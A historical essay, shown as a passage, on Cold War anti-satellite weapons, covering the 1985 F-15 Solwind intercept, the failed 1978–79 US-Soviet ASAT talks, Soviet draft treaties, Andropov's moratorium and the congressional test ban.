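A star was useful for testing the sensor because, like a satellite, it is a warm object against the cold background of space. But a star does not move like a satellite, so tracking one could not show that the vehicle would hit a satellite.

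The General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress, examined preparations for the third flight in *Status Of The U.S. Antisatellite Program* (1985). It reported that an independent Air Force group had identified 30 technical concerns in May 1985, rating two as high risk and 12 as medium. The group put the chance of achieving all the major objectives at less than 50 per cent, although it thought the chance of learning something useful was good. Air Force officials said they would resolve the 30 concerns before the flight, but that no further reasonable steps would improve the odds.

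President Reagan approved the test on 20 August. The target was Solwind (P78-1), an American research satellite that had observed the Sun since 1979. Some of its instruments were still working, although some accounts call it defunct.

On 13 September Major Doug Pearson flew the F-15 to the launch point and released the missile. The homing vehicle struck Solwind about 555 km above the Earth at roughly 15,000 miles per hour (6.7 km per second), according to the defence website 19FortyFive. The satellite broke apart, and no other aircraft has destroyed one.

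The collision left about 285 pieces of debris large enough to track from the ground, roughly six times as many such pieces as the average Soviet interception test. The thin upper atmosphere gradually slowed them, but the last did not fall out of orbit until the early 2000s. A weapon that destroyed several satellites a week this way would have created a lasting hazard for satellites in low orbit, including American ones.

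The hit showed that the design could work despite the review group's doubts. It was weak evidence of how often the weapon would work in a war, because the Air Force had chosen the target and prepared for months. The Air Force had planned 12 flight tests but flew only two more after the hit. In December 1985 Congress banned tests against objects in space, and the 1986 flights complied with the ban.

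### Reagan's case for the weapon

Reagan gave deterrence a much larger role than Ford's panel had. The White House's *The U.S. Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Program* (1987), a report to Congress, repeats his 1982 policy that the weapon should deter threats to American and allied satellites and deny enemies the use of satellites that supported their forces. It argues that a president without such a weapon could respond to a Soviet attack on a satellite only by doing little, which might invite more attacks, or by taking some other military action, which the Soviet Union might see as an escalation. It considers destroying a Soviet satellite in return a clearer and more limited response.

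The report's evidence comes from past American military exercises. These could show what choices an American president would face, but not whether the prospect of retaliation would have deterred Soviet leaders. The 1976 panel had said it would not. If each side had attacked the other's satellites, the United States might also have suffered more because it depended more heavily on satellites.

The case for protecting the fleet had changed less since 1976. But the 1987 report also listed as threats the satellites that took photographs or intercepted signals to support Soviet land forces. Some of these satellites also verified arms agreements, so adding them to the list made it more likely that the weapon would be aimed at satellites that each side had agreed to leave alone.

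### Cancellation in 1988

In May 1987 the administration still planned to continue the program. The Defense Department wanted three tests against instrumented targets in space during 1988 and money to prepare for production. A Pentagon study had found the F-15 missile to be "the only viable path" to a weapon in the near term. But the administration cancelled the missile in 1988, after Vought had built 15 and the Air Force had launched five.

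Rising costs were one reason. The GAO's *U.S. Antisatellite Program Needs a Fresh Look* (1983) put the programme at $3.6 billion and questioned whether it was the right weapon for the mission. By the end of 1984 the Pentagon's estimate was $4.1 billion, or about $36 million for each of the 112 planned missiles. That included $1.4 billion for development and $2.6 billion for procurement. The increase between the two estimates was about 13 per cent, though The Space Review describes a "massive increase in costs". Auditors expected the cost to keep rising because the contractor's production estimates were higher than the Air Force had planned for.

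The missile's limited reach was another problem. By 1987 the Pentagon was studying a more powerful booster for the F-15 version and a ground-launched version, because Soviet satellites had improved. It was also looking at ground-based lasers. Buying 112 of the existing missiles made less sense if the Air Force might soon need a different system to reach the targets.

The ban on tests made both problems worse. The GAO's *U.S. Antisatellite Program* (1986) described tests against targets as vital to the programme. Without them, the Air Force could not find out whether the Solwind hit was typical, and it would have had to ask Congress for production money based on a single interception. The administration ended the programme after Congress had made it much harder to continue, although 19FortyFive writes that Congress killed it.

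The Space Review suggests that the Navy may also have come to see the Soviet ocean-surveillance satellites as less of a threat, or found other ways to counter them. Either change would have removed the main reason for Ford's order. The Space Review also reports a retired Air Force official's claim that the service secretly kept the missile usable for a year after the public cancellation. If the claim is true, Soviet leaders who saw the programme end in 1988 could not have been sure that the weapon was gone.

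## The anti-satellite talks of 1978–79

President Carter proposed limits on anti-satellite weapons to the Soviet Union in March 1977, two months after Ford ordered the new American interceptor. American and Soviet delegations met for three rounds of talks between June 1978 and June 1979. By May 1979 they were working on a joint draft, which American officials hoped to finish before a summit in June. The summit passed without an agreement on anti-satellite weapons, and the delegations never met again.

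Most of the evidence about the Soviet position comes from American telegrams. *Soviet-American Talks 1978–1979 on Prohibition of Antisatellite Weapons* (2019), by the Russian historians Yungblud and Zboyev, cites the memoirs of the chief Soviet negotiator but also relies heavily on American documents.

### Washington's divisions

Carter told reporters in March 1977 that he had suggested both countries "forgo the opportunity to destroy observation satellites". Bateman, in *Mutually assured surveillance at risk*, concludes from declassified papers that Carter sought the limits as part of his wider arms-control agenda. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance had a more immediate reason, because Congress had questioned him at length about whether American satellites could keep checking Soviet compliance with the SALT agreements. Shulman's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1977) records that Vance told the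 Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in October that limits on anti-satellite weapons would significantly affect whether the Senate ratified SALT, and that an American proposal would arrive soon.

American officials could not agree on a proposal. Slocombe wrote in December 1977 that the subject had at first seemed suited to quick decisions, but that new complications kept arising. NASA, the CIA, the Joint Chiefs' staff and the intelligence community's staff all wanted to go more slowly, partly because the United States would be negotiating from a weaker position. Slocombe agreed, warning that the government would have "time to repent" a hasty proposal. Officials postponed the meeting that was to settle these questions from 22 December to 15 February 1978.

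At that meeting they accepted a framework for a treaty, which the National Security Council recorded:

| Activity | In peacetime | In war |
|---|---|---|
| Testing anti-satellite weapons in space or against objects in space | Banned | Banned |
| Using such weapons or readying them for use | Banned | Banned |
| Electronic warfare against the other side's satellites | Banned | Allowed |
| Other interference with the other side's space systems | Banned | Banned |
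| Testing electronic weapons in space and against space objects | Allowed | Allowed |
| Research, and tests that stay out of space | Allowed | Allowed |

Carter wrote "seems in conflict" in the margin of the summary and drew arrows to the ban on testing anti-satellite weapons in space and to the permission to test electronic ones there. A jammer that disables a satellite is an anti-satellite weapon, so the framework both banned and allowed the same test. The exception would have let the Pentagon continue with the secret electronic equipment Ford had ordered, and the United States could still have jammed Soviet satellites in a war.

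The White House committee left open whether to accept the Soviet lead or keep testing until both sides were equal. Waiting for equality would also have given Soviet engineers time to improve their interceptor. Officials were still arguing about this 14 months later. In April 1979, the Washington Post article *Soviets Ceased Antisatellite Testing 11 Months Ago* (Wilson, 1979) reported that some Pentagon and CIA specialists saw no possibility of equality until the United States had flight-tested its own weapon. Others wanted to stop both programmes before they produced something more lethal.

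The committee withheld its framework from the Soviet government. It asked Vance to propose a smaller agreement, informally and without publicity. Both countries would define an attack on the other's satellites as a hostile act and immediately stop testing in space as a sign of good faith.

### Three rounds

The Soviet government agreed in March 1978 to an exploratory meeting. *ASAT Arms Control*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1985 report, gives the dates of the rounds of talks.

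| Round | Dates | Main developments |
|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | 8–16 June 1978 | The Soviet side raised the question of "hostile acts" by satellites |
| Bern | 23 January–16 February 1979 | The Soviet side pressed two questions: whose satellites would an agreement protect, and would it protect "illegal" ones? |
| Vienna | 23 April–15 June 1979 | The sides debated the hostile-acts exception and exchanged drafts |

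Paul Warnke, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led the American team in Helsinki. His deputy, Robert Buchheim, took over for 1979. Ambassador Oleg Khlestov led the Soviet side. Khlestov said at the opening that nobody should link the new talks to SALT, according to *Talks aim to curb killer satellites* (Press, 1978), a news-agency report in a New Zealand newspaper. Vance had already told Dobrynin that the talks and SALT were connected.

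The American delegation received its instructions late. Brzezinski issued those for the Helsinki round on 6 June, two days before it began (*Instructions to US Delegation to ASAT Talks with the Soviets*, 1978), and those for Bern only a day before (*Instructions to the US Delegation to the ASAT Talks with the Soviets*, 1979). After Bern, the second of the three rounds, Vance admitted to Carter that the United States had still not given the Soviets "clear, firm U.S. positions" on either of the questions that worried them most (*Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*).

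### Whose satellites?

According to Vance's memorandum, written around 12 March 1979, the Soviet delegation cared whose satellites an agreement covered because it feared that the United States might claim protection for a satellite that was American in name but served another country, such as China.

Vance suggested covering any satellite that either side had launched and still used, alone or with others. This would protect a communications satellite that the United States launched and shared with its allies, but not one that it launched and then handed over to China. Satellites that China launched for itself would also fall outside the agreement, so the Soviet Union would remain free to plan attacks on them.

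Washington lost little from this, because its main aim was to protect the satellites it used. The dispute had narrowed by mid-May, when Vance told Dobrynin that the sides seemed to be nearing an understanding.

### The Space Shuttle

The American Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown, was designed to be able to catch a satellite in orbit and bring it back to Earth. According to the news report from Helsinki, American experts could use it to seize satellites intact and study them. Soviet officials thought that if the Shuttle could capture American satellites, it could also capture Soviet ones, so they wanted any agreement to cover it. The American government denied that it planned to use the Shuttle as a weapon. Limits on approaching satellites would also have interfered with the Shuttle's ordinary work, which was to launch, repair and retrieve American satellites.

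The dispute was partly about how to define "anti-satellite weapon." A definition covering anything able to disable a satellite would include the Shuttle, while one limited to equipment built for that purpose would let a government develop the same ability under another name.

One way around this problem was to ban particular acts. The Soviet delegation had proposed forbidding either side to push the other's satellites out of orbit, and the Americans accepted a ban on changing the satellites' trajectories. A Shuttle crew that carried off a Soviet satellite would have broken that rule even if they had not damaged the satellite. The rule would not have reassured a Soviet planner who expected the United States to ignore it in a war, but the same was true of every other rule under discussion.

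The State Department's *Preface* to its published documents on Carter's arms-control policy says that the Shuttle and technical definitions hampered the talks. Vance mentioned neither when he set out the main open questions for Carter in March 1979 and for Dobrynin in May. The Shuttle was probably less of an obstacle by then than the *Preface* suggests, although Vance was not listing every dispute.

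### How long to suspend testing

The United States proposed that both sides stop testing for one year. Vance told Carter that they could reach an agreement by the summit only if Moscow replied favourably and soon. According to Wilson, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown thought a one-year freeze might be feasible because neither side had tested in the preceding year.

The length of the suspension mattered because the two programmes were at different stages. The American missile was not due to fly before 1980, so a year's pause would hardly have delayed it. As *ASAT Arms Control* points out, a short moratorium would have held back Soviet tests in space while American engineers kept working on the ground. An indefinite ban might have left the United States permanently behind.

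Yungblud and Zboyev argue that Washington asked its diplomats to win Soviet concessions without offering anything equivalent. That description fits the one-year suspension, but it fits a permanent ban less well, because a permanent ban would have stopped an American weapon that Pentagon specialists considered far superior to the Soviet one. Brown thought the United States had the technology to win a race in space weapons if it was willing to pay.

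*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* in Moscow (1979) records that on 17 May Vance welcomed the Soviet response to the proposed suspension and told Dobrynin that he would find the American reply encouraging. Vance did not say how long a suspension Moscow had in mind. Early public accounts, by contrast, reported that Moscow rejected the suspension.

If a one-year suspension had begun at the June 1979 summit, it would have delayed only one Soviet test, the one in April 1980, by about two months. It would not have delayed any American test, because the F-15 missile first flew in 1984. It would have mattered mainly if the two governments had renewed it.

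### Verification

Slocombe worried about small violations of a ban. A state that hid ten nuclear missiles when both sides had thousands would gain very little, but ten hidden interceptors would matter much more because the Soviet weapon threatened only about 15 American satellites.

The Soviet government did not admit to having an interceptor, which made it harder to negotiate limits on owning one. It was also bringing an improved model into service during the talks. The American framework of February 1978 would have banned readying such weapons for use, but the United States could not easily have determined by satellite whether a rocket in a Soviet storage building was ready to attack a satellite.

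The committee that approved the framework asked for a study of new ways to check compliance, including techniques for helping satellites survive an attack. Such techniques could help with verification if, for example, a satellite survived long enough to report what was happening to it. Without that evidence, its owner might not be able to tell an attack from a breakdown.

By 1979 the delegations were discussing a ban on attacking satellites and a pause in tests. Both were easier to verify than a ban on owning weapons, and Vance did not include verification among the main open questions that spring. The difficulty of verification had probably limited what Washington asked for more than it delayed agreement on a text in Vienna.

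### The argument of 4 May

The American committee had wanted the term "hostile act" to mean an attack on a satellite, but from Helsinki onward the Soviet delegation used it for something a satellite might do. The delegation proposed that a state could still attack a satellite that it judged to be committing hostile acts.

It was never clear which satellites the Soviet side meant. Vance gave the example of satellites that broadcast directly to the public in other countries. The Soviet government often described such broadcasts as a violation of its sovereignty. In Helsinki the Soviet delegates said they were worried about other countries, not the United States. In Bern the Americans gathered that the United States was a concern after all. When Buchheim raised this change in Vienna, Khlestov replied that "concerned" was not quite the right word, since the case was hypothetical and could arise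 from either side or from elsewhere.

The fullest debate took place at the Soviet embassy in Vienna on 4 May 1979, with four people on each side. Buchheim (1979) reported it to Washington the same day in *Telegram From the Embassy in Austria*. He began by arguing that the agreement should forbid damaging or destroying a satellite or changing its trajectory, but should not deal with what satellites were used for. He said a government that objected to a satellite's mission could respond in any other way.

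Khlestov asked for an example of a way to deal with a satellite other than blowing it up. Buchheim told him to ask his own experts, and said he could not believe that the Soviet Union could think of nothing else. Jamming was the obvious answer, but Buchheim did not mention it, perhaps because Carter had decided in 1978 to leave electronic warfare out of the ban and the American programme was secret.

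The Soviet side wanted a longer list of forbidden acts, covering anything that would stop a satellite from working normally, including interference with its onboard equipment. Khlestov pointed out that a state that accepted such a list would have no effective means left against a satellite that was harming it. The Soviet Union therefore needed an exception more than the United States did, whose narrower ban left jamming available. A compromise might have paired a short list with a narrow exception, but on 4 May each side was defending its own combination of ban and exception.

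Khlestov also thought the exception would discourage misuse, because nobody would want to use a satellite for hostile purposes if the text stated clearly what could happen to it.

The Americans objected that each government would decide for itself what counted as hostile. General Bradburn, a member of the American team, said the exception would let a state do exactly what it could have done without an agreement. Buchheim said the United States was uneasy about a text that banned certain acts and then allowed a government to carry them out quickly "if something angered it".

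The exception could have covered the Soviet ocean-surveillance satellites, the main targets of the planned American weapon. These satellites helped to aim missiles at American ships. An American president could easily have called that a hostile act and destroyed them without breaking the agreement. Soviet leaders could have said the same of the US Navy's ocean-surveillance satellites. The exception would therefore have removed protection from the satellites that each side had the strongest military reasons to attack. The American version would have protected them, and so would have ruled out the main use Washington intended for its own weapon.

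### Did the American answer meet the point about time?

In place of the exception, Buchheim proposed that the two governments first consult about a troublesome satellite. They could then amend the agreement if necessary, and in an extreme case one of them could withdraw. Khlestov replied that a state might have only minutes or hours to deal with a hostile satellite, while withdrawal would take weeks or months. He saw little value in a written promise to consult, because governments normally agreed to talk when asked.

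Buchheim answered that a danger of this kind would not appear without warning. He found it hard to take seriously a monster that might suddenly "devour the whole city of Cleveland with one bite". If the Soviet Union started building one, he said, the United States would find out beforehand and would want to discuss it. If Moscow already had a real problem in mind, the two sides should consult about it now.

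Khlestov was right on the narrow question of time. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, and an amendment needed the other side's consent. Consultation could begin within minutes, but failed consultation did not give either government permission to act. Buchheim's reply depended on a prediction that there would always be warning. This was reasonable for a large new weapon, which would need tests, but less convincing for a satellite with a secret payload, particularly as American officials had spent two years worrying about how much they could monitor.

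Still, the Soviet Union could not have used a right to act within minutes. Even with an interceptor ready and the first launch opportunity usable, a typical attack would have taken 7.5 to 9 hours, including the wait for that opportunity and the pursuit of the target. Washington and Moscow could have exchanged several messages in that time. The exception would have mattered more for faster weapons that neither side yet had in service, such as powerful lasers or the American missile launched from an F-15.

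The Soviet government would not have needed to respond urgently to every hostile satellite. If a foreign satellite had broadcast television, the government might have been angry, but it could have jammed the signal while it protested.

To cover a real emergency, Vance had suggested in March that the agreement refer to the inherent right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter. He reasoned that this would concede a right to use force only against a satellite that posed a military threat. He also wanted the United States to remain free to defend itself against the Soviet interceptor. On 17 May he told Dobrynin that the United States was prepared to reaffirm this right, alongside the three steps that Buchheim had described.

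Self-defence needs no notice period, so the Charter clause dealt with Khlestov's point in the most serious cases. It shared a weakness with the Soviet exception, since a government would still have to judge for itself whether it was under attack. But the Charter's term, "armed attack", is much narrower than "hostile act", and a state that acts in self-defence must report to the Security Council. The remaining dispute was mainly over satellites that harmed a country without attacking it. The American procedures were slow for such cases, but there was also little apparent need for speed.

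### The drafts of May 1979

On 16 May, at the eighth full meeting of the Vienna round, the delegations exchanged draft texts. The next day Vance told Dobrynin that the delegations had begun work on a joint draft. According to the State Department, he reported progress on the test suspension and on which satellites to cover, and said hostile acts were probably the hardest question left. He said the Soviet wording would make the agreement "hollow". Vance had reason to stress the progress because he was trying to persuade Dobrynin that a deal was within reach.

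Dobrynin's questions exposed some gaps in the American position. He asked what sort of consultations Washington had in mind. Vance said the delegations in Vienna should work out the procedures, although 13 days earlier Buchheim had offered consultation as a substitute for the exception. Dobrynin also asked whether the agreement would be a treaty, which would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, or an executive agreement, which would not. Vance replied that they could decide that later.

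The summit was a month away, and before then the delegations would have had to settle the exception, write the consultation procedures, merge two drafts and get the resulting text approved in both capitals. The round ended on 15 June because, according to *ASAT Arms Control*, both delegations felt they could go no further without consultation and study at home. They agreed that either side could tell the other through diplomatic channels when it was ready to resume. Three days later, in the same city, Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II.

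### Why the talks failed

Yungblud and Zboyev write that the two governments first suspended the talks while waiting for SALT II to be ratified. In December 1979, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Relations worsened, and the Senate never approved the treaty. The State Department notes that Carter also became preoccupied with the invasion and the crisis over the American hostages in Iran. The Soviet Union tested its interceptor again in April 1980. The talks never resumed, although neither government formally withdrew from them.

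The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Impact of Reagan’s Strategic Defense Initiative* attributes the lack of an agreement by the summit to disagreement about what to constrain. The record of the Vienna round supports this, and the hostile-acts exception is the clearest example. Poor relations do not explain the failure very well, since the two governments finished SALT II in the same month as the summit. The invasion of Afghanistan explains why there was no fourth round in 1980, but it came six months after the summit.

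American indecision also contributed. Fifteen months passed between Carter's proposal and the first meeting, and Washington was still preparing its answers to the main Soviet questions after the second round. The Charter clause that Vance suggested in March 1979 relied on a principle that the Outer Space Treaty already applied to space. If the delegation had been able to offer the clause in Helsinki, the two sides would have had a year to argue about its wording. The slow start did not settle the question of the Soviet lead, though Slocombe could have replied that a faster one would have produced a worse proposal.

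That question would have come up again if the talks had continued. A ban on attacks and a short suspension of tests were achievable because they allowed both countries to keep their programmes. Carter's larger aim, a comprehensive ban, would have required both to give up their weapons, although the Soviet Union did not admit to having one and the United States had not yet tested its own.

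## The Soviet moratorium and the congressional test ban, 1981–1988

The talks of 1978–79 ended without an agreement, but both countries later suspended their tests. The Soviet leader Yuri Andropov announced a test moratorium in August 1983. Congress imposed a similar one on the Reagan administration, against its wishes, in December 1985. Neither suspension was part of a treaty, and both allowed work on new weapons.

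### The Soviet drafts of 1981 and 1983

The UN General Assembly's *Conclusion of a Treaty on the Prohibition of the Stationing of Weapons* (1981) contains a draft treaty from the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. His second, much broader draft appears in the UN General Assembly's *Conclusion of a Treaty on the Prohibition of the Use of Force* (1983).

| Subject | 1981 draft | 1983 draft |
|---|---|---|
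| Weapons in orbit | No placing of weapons of any kind in orbit | No testing or deployment of space-based weapons |
| Anti-satellite weapons based on the ground or on aircraft | No limit on possession or testing | No new ones; states destroy those they have |
| Attacks on satellites | No destroying, damaging, disturbing or diverting the satellites of other parties, if these carry no weapons | The same ban, covering the satellites of all other states, without the condition |
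| Crewed spacecraft | No weapons on board | No military use or testing |
| Checking compliance | National technical means and consultation | The same, plus a committee that any party could have convened within a month |
| United Nations Charter | Parties use space objects in accordance with it | Rights and obligations under it stay the same |
| Withdrawal | Six months' notice | No provision |
| Entry into force | Five ratifications | Five, including the Soviet Union and the United States |

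The 1981 draft would not have affected the American F-15 missile, which never entered orbit. *ASAT Arms Control* concludes that both countries could have kept their existing weapons. The Soviet interceptor's case is less clear, because it carried explosives into orbit for a revolution or two. On a literal reading of the draft, the Soviet Union could have stored the interceptor but not launched it.

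The draft excluded armed satellites from protection, a narrower exception than the one for hostile acts in 1978–79. A satellite that broadcast television or tracked ships would have kept its protection. But the draft did not provide for inspections, so a government could still have attacked a secret satellite by claiming that it was armed.

The 1983 draft dropped this condition and preserved states' rights under the United Nations Charter, including self-defence. Cyrus Vance had offered much the same formula in 1979. The new draft also protected the satellites of every other state, although Soviet negotiators had worried in 1979 about protecting China's.

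The draft treaty's most ambitious clause required states to destroy any anti-satellite systems "that they may already have", though the Soviet government had still not admitted to having any. The draft did not define such a system, so it was unclear whether the nuclear-armed missile interceptors around Moscow would count. The ban on disturbing a satellite's "normal functioning", which was in both drafts, might have covered jamming. The clause on crewed spacecraft would have stopped the Space Shuttle from launching military satellites, including those that verified arms agreements. *ASAT Arms Control* described the United States as unlikely to accept that clause.

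In the White House memo *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, Stearman (1981) agreed with State Department analysts that the Shuttle's first flight, in April 1981, might have prompted that year's Soviet draft treaty.

The second draft came five months after President Reagan announced the missile-defence research that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). It would have banned any weapons that SDI put into orbit, but it was probably not a direct response to the programme. Podvig (2013), in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party adviser on the defence industry. He found no sign that Soviet leaders or weapons designers appreciated the scale of the American programme in 1983. He sees the draft as a continuation of earlier Soviet efforts and a response to scientists campaigning against anti-satellite weapons.

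The Reagan administration refused to negotiate on either draft. Some American experts thought Moscow wanted propaganda, while others thought it wanted to limit a technology in which the United States would excel. Moscow may have had both motives.

### Andropov's condition

Andropov announced the moratorium to a group of American senators in the Kremlin on 18 August 1983. Issraelyan (1983), in *Letter Dated 25 August 1983 Addressed to the Chairman of the Committee*, forwarded the official text. The Soviet Union promised not to put anti-satellite weapons into space for as long as the United States and all other countries "refrain from stationing" such weapons there.

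This wording ruled out tests of the Soviet interceptor, which had to enter orbit to attack. It did not require the Soviet Union to take the weapon out of service. It also did not clearly cover the F-15 missile, which would pass through space for a few minutes without being stationed there. Soviet officials later described the condition in several different ways:

- In June 1984 Konstantin Chernenko, Andropov's successor, said that the moratorium would last unless the United States carried out new tests, according to The Press' *U.S. cool on move to ban space weapons* (1984).
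- In May 1985 General Nikolai Chervov of the Soviet General Staff said that it would end if the United States completed its tests of the F-15 missile.
- In September 1985 the news agency TASS said that it would end if the United States tested a weapon against a target in space.

Eight days after the *Washington Post* reported the TASS statement, a missile launched from an F-15 destroyed the American satellite Solwind. The Soviet Union did not resume testing. The following April, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Make a ‘Star Wars’ Threat of Own* reported the same Soviet threat again. Soviet leaders evidently saw more advantage in continuing the moratorium than in carrying out their threat.

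The moratorium required little sacrifice from the Soviets at first, since their last test had taken place 14 months before Andropov announced it. Western military experts quoted in NZPA-Reuter's *Andropov’s space vow cautiously welcomed* thought he had timed the announcement to precede the first flight of the American missile. The senators who met him also suspected that he wanted to turn international opinion against the American tests. But Pell, Long and colleagues (1983), in *Dangerous Stalemate*, recommended taking the treaty proposal seriously and reopening talks to find out whether Moscow would accept the necessary verification, as Andropov had told them it would.

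In June 1984 the Soviet government proposed talks in Vienna on space weapons, with a mutual moratorium on testing and deployment from the day the talks opened. The Reagan administration agreed to talk but refused the moratorium and wanted to discuss nuclear missiles too. The plan collapsed within weeks. When wider negotiations on nuclear and space arms began in Geneva in March 1985, the Soviet delegation insisted that the United States first end SDI, and the negotiators made little progress on anti-satellite weapons.

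### The administration's case and the replies

The Reagan administration argued that a ban would be too hard to verify. According to the White House's 1987 report, the United States had so few important satellites that even small-scale cheating would be dangerous. Inspections might also expose American secrets. A country could secretly prepare to leave an agreement and get a head start on building banned weapons.

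The Office of Technology Assessment's *Workshop on Arms Control in Space* (1984) records a discussion of these objections among 25 scientists, officials, legislators and other experts, who agreed that a ban on testing would be easier to verify than a ban on possession. A new weapon would need many tests before commanders could trust it to destroy several satellites quickly or reach geostationary orbit, and other countries would probably detect some of those tests. Opponents of a treaty replied that even an unreliable secret weapon might matter. Their objection carries some weight for a surprise attack on one valuable satellite, but much less for a campaign against many.

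A test ban could do less to limit the existing Soviet interceptor. The administration complained that a freeze would leave the Soviet Union with the only operational weapon. It argued that Moscow could accept a moratorium because its interceptor was already proven and the pause had not made its crews less proficient. The claim about the crews was doubtful, because in 1980 a Soviet interceptor taken from long storage had missed its target three times.

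Most of the workshop's participants thought neither the Soviet nor the American weapon posed a severe military threat, and considered the American one clearly better. Many supporters of a treaty would have let both sides keep the weapons they already had. The Federation of American Scientists had argued in November 1983 that a moratorium was possible because neither country could yet threaten the other's vital satellites. But such an arrangement would not have satisfied an administration that wanted a working weapon, because a test ban would have stopped testing of the American missile before anyone knew whether it worked.

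Reagan's officials also wanted to be able to destroy the Soviet satellites that guided missiles to American ships. A comprehensive ban would have protected those satellites. The workshop's participants noticed that this aim conflicted with the administration's other aim, deterrence. If the United States planned to attack Soviet satellites early in a war, it could not also protect its own satellites by threatening to attack Soviet ones. Many thought that threatening to retaliate against targets on Earth would deter the Soviet Union at least as well.

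Even some opponents of a ban doubted the military case for anti-satellite weapons. In *Space Weapons, The Key to Assured Survival*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Foelber (1984) thought it made little sense for the United States to attack satellites first, because the Soviet Union depended less on satellites and might accept losing its own in exchange for destroying America's. Foelber suggested that jamming might protect American forces from Soviet satellites, although its effectiveness was uncertain.

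Foelber objected mainly that a ban would block missile defence. A weapon able to hit a warhead in space could also hit a satellite, which is an easier target, so a strict ban on testing anti-satellite weapons would have prevented many SDI experiments. The workshop's participants agreed that the two technologies overlapped but pointed out that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty already severely restricted such experiments.

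The overlap also gave supporters of missile defence a reason to want limits on anti-satellite weapons. A system that attacked missiles soon after launch would need satellites to detect them, and perhaps to carry the weapons, and better anti-satellite weapons would put those satellites at risk. Soviet planners later counted on this vulnerability. In Podvig's account, a set of Soviet anti-satellite projects aimed at SDI would have cost less than one per cent as much as the main Soviet programme of space weapons and launchers.

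The two sides also disagreed about how American tests would affect Moscow. In August 1985 the White House (1985) said that testing could give the Soviet Union an incentive to reach agreements. The Christian Science Monitor's *Lift the ban on ASAT testing*, which opposed the ban's supporters, said they thought testing would encourage the Soviets to build better weapons. The Soviet papers support the latter view. In November 1984, two weeks after the second flight of the F-15 missile, the Soviet government ordered its own aircraft-launched weapon, Kontakt, which was to reach satellites up to 600 km high.

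### Congress attaches conditions, 1983–1985

Congress could not negotiate with the Soviet Union, but it controlled government spending. In 1981 and 1982 several members introduced resolutions calling for talks or a ban on space weapons, but none of the resolutions left committee. Supporters then proposed amendments to the annual defence bills.

In 1983 the House of Representatives defeated two amendments to restrict anti-satellite weapons. One, by George Brown, a California Democrat, would have denied money for buying the anti-satellite missile launched from the F-15. The other, by John Seiberling, an Ohio Democrat, would have forbidden flight tests until Congress authorised them. The Senate unanimously passed a milder amendment by Paul Tsongas, a Massachusetts Democrat. It withheld money for tests against objects in space unless the president certified that he was seeking a "mutual, verifiable,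 and comprehensive ban" in good faith and that national security required the tests in the meantime. The amendment did not cover lasers. Congress also held back $19.4 million for early production work until 45 days after the president had reported on arms control in space.

The House went further on 23 May 1984, a date given in the Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT*. It adopted an amendment by Brown that withheld money for tests against objects in space until the president certified that the Soviet Union had conducted a test after the bill became law. Al Gore, then a representative from Tennessee, widened the condition to include a test by any other foreign power. The Senate preferred an amendment by Tsongas and John Warner, a Virginia Republican, and Congress adopted it with minor changes. The president now had to certify that:

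- the United States was seeking in good faith the "strictest possible limitations" consistent with its security;
- tests were necessary to avert "clear and irrevocable harm to the national security";
- tests would not irreversibly and gravely impair the prospects for negotiations; and
- tests complied with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

A separate spending law prohibited tests against objects in space until 1 March 1985 or 15 days after the certification, whichever was later. It allowed no more than three such tests in the fiscal year, which ended on 30 September.

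These conditions were weak because they depended on the president's judgement. The new law also no longer required him to seek a comprehensive ban. Reagan certified all four points on 20 August 1985 and, in the same statement, called a comprehensive ban unverifiable and contrary to American interests. The Air Force destroyed the Solwind satellite 24 days later.

### The ban of December 1985

Brown's approach was harder for the administration to satisfy. His 1985 amendment, summarised in the Voteview database of congressional votes as *99th Congress > House > Vote 178* (1985), prohibited tests against objects in space unless the president certified that the Soviet Union had resumed testing. It also included an addition by Steny Hoyer, a Maryland Democrat, that gave the Air Force $20 million to make space systems harder to disable, so members could oppose testing the weapon and support protecting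 satellites in the same vote.

The table lists the main votes recorded by Voteview. John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the effort in the Senate.

| Date | Chamber | Proposal | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May 1985 | Senate | Kerry: moratorium for fiscal years 1985 and 1986 | 35–50 | Rejected |
| 26 June 1985 | House | Brown: no tests unless the Soviet Union resumes | 229–193 | Passed |
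| 8 August 1986 | Senate | Warner: set aside Kerry's ban | 55–43 | Kerry's ban rejected |
| 13 August 1986 | House | Brown: continue the ban while the Soviet moratorium lasts | 222–197 | Passed |
| 19 May 1987 | House | Brown: continue the ban while the Soviet Union refrains | 229–188 | Passed |
| 28 April 1988 | House | Brown: continue the ban unless the Soviet Union tests | 197–205 | Rejected |

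Although the Senate had rejected Kerry's proposal, the ban became law in December 1985 as part of a large spending bill, so Reagan could have stopped it only by vetoing the whole bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Continue ASAT Testing Reported* describes a flat ban on testing the missile against objects in space through 30 September 1986. Peace Magazine treats it as half of a mutual freeze that would end if Moscow abandoned its moratorium, the same condition as in Brown's June amendment.

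The two suspensions reinforced each other without any agreement between the governments. Moscow had said it would feel free to test against a target if the United States did, and the Air Force could ask to resume its own tests if the Soviet Union tested its interceptor. Each country could detect the other's tests in orbit with equipment it already had, so neither needed inspectors. A spending restriction required only a bill that the president was willing to sign, whereas a treaty would have required Soviet consent and the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

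The arrangement was also easy to undo, since Congress had to renew its ban each year and the Soviet government could withdraw its promise at any time. The Soviet pause was already 28 months old when the ban began and had continued after the Solwind test. The ban gave Moscow a new reason to maintain it, because a single Soviet test could have freed the Air Force to resume work on a better weapon.

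### What continued despite the suspensions

The American ban covered only tests against objects in space, so the Air Force aimed the missile's sensor at stars in its two 1986 flights. An official told the *Los Angeles Times* that the Air Force wanted to learn whether heat from flying through the atmosphere affected the sensor.

SDI went much further on 5 September 1986 with an experiment called Delta 180. Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Co-orbital Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) describes how it worked:

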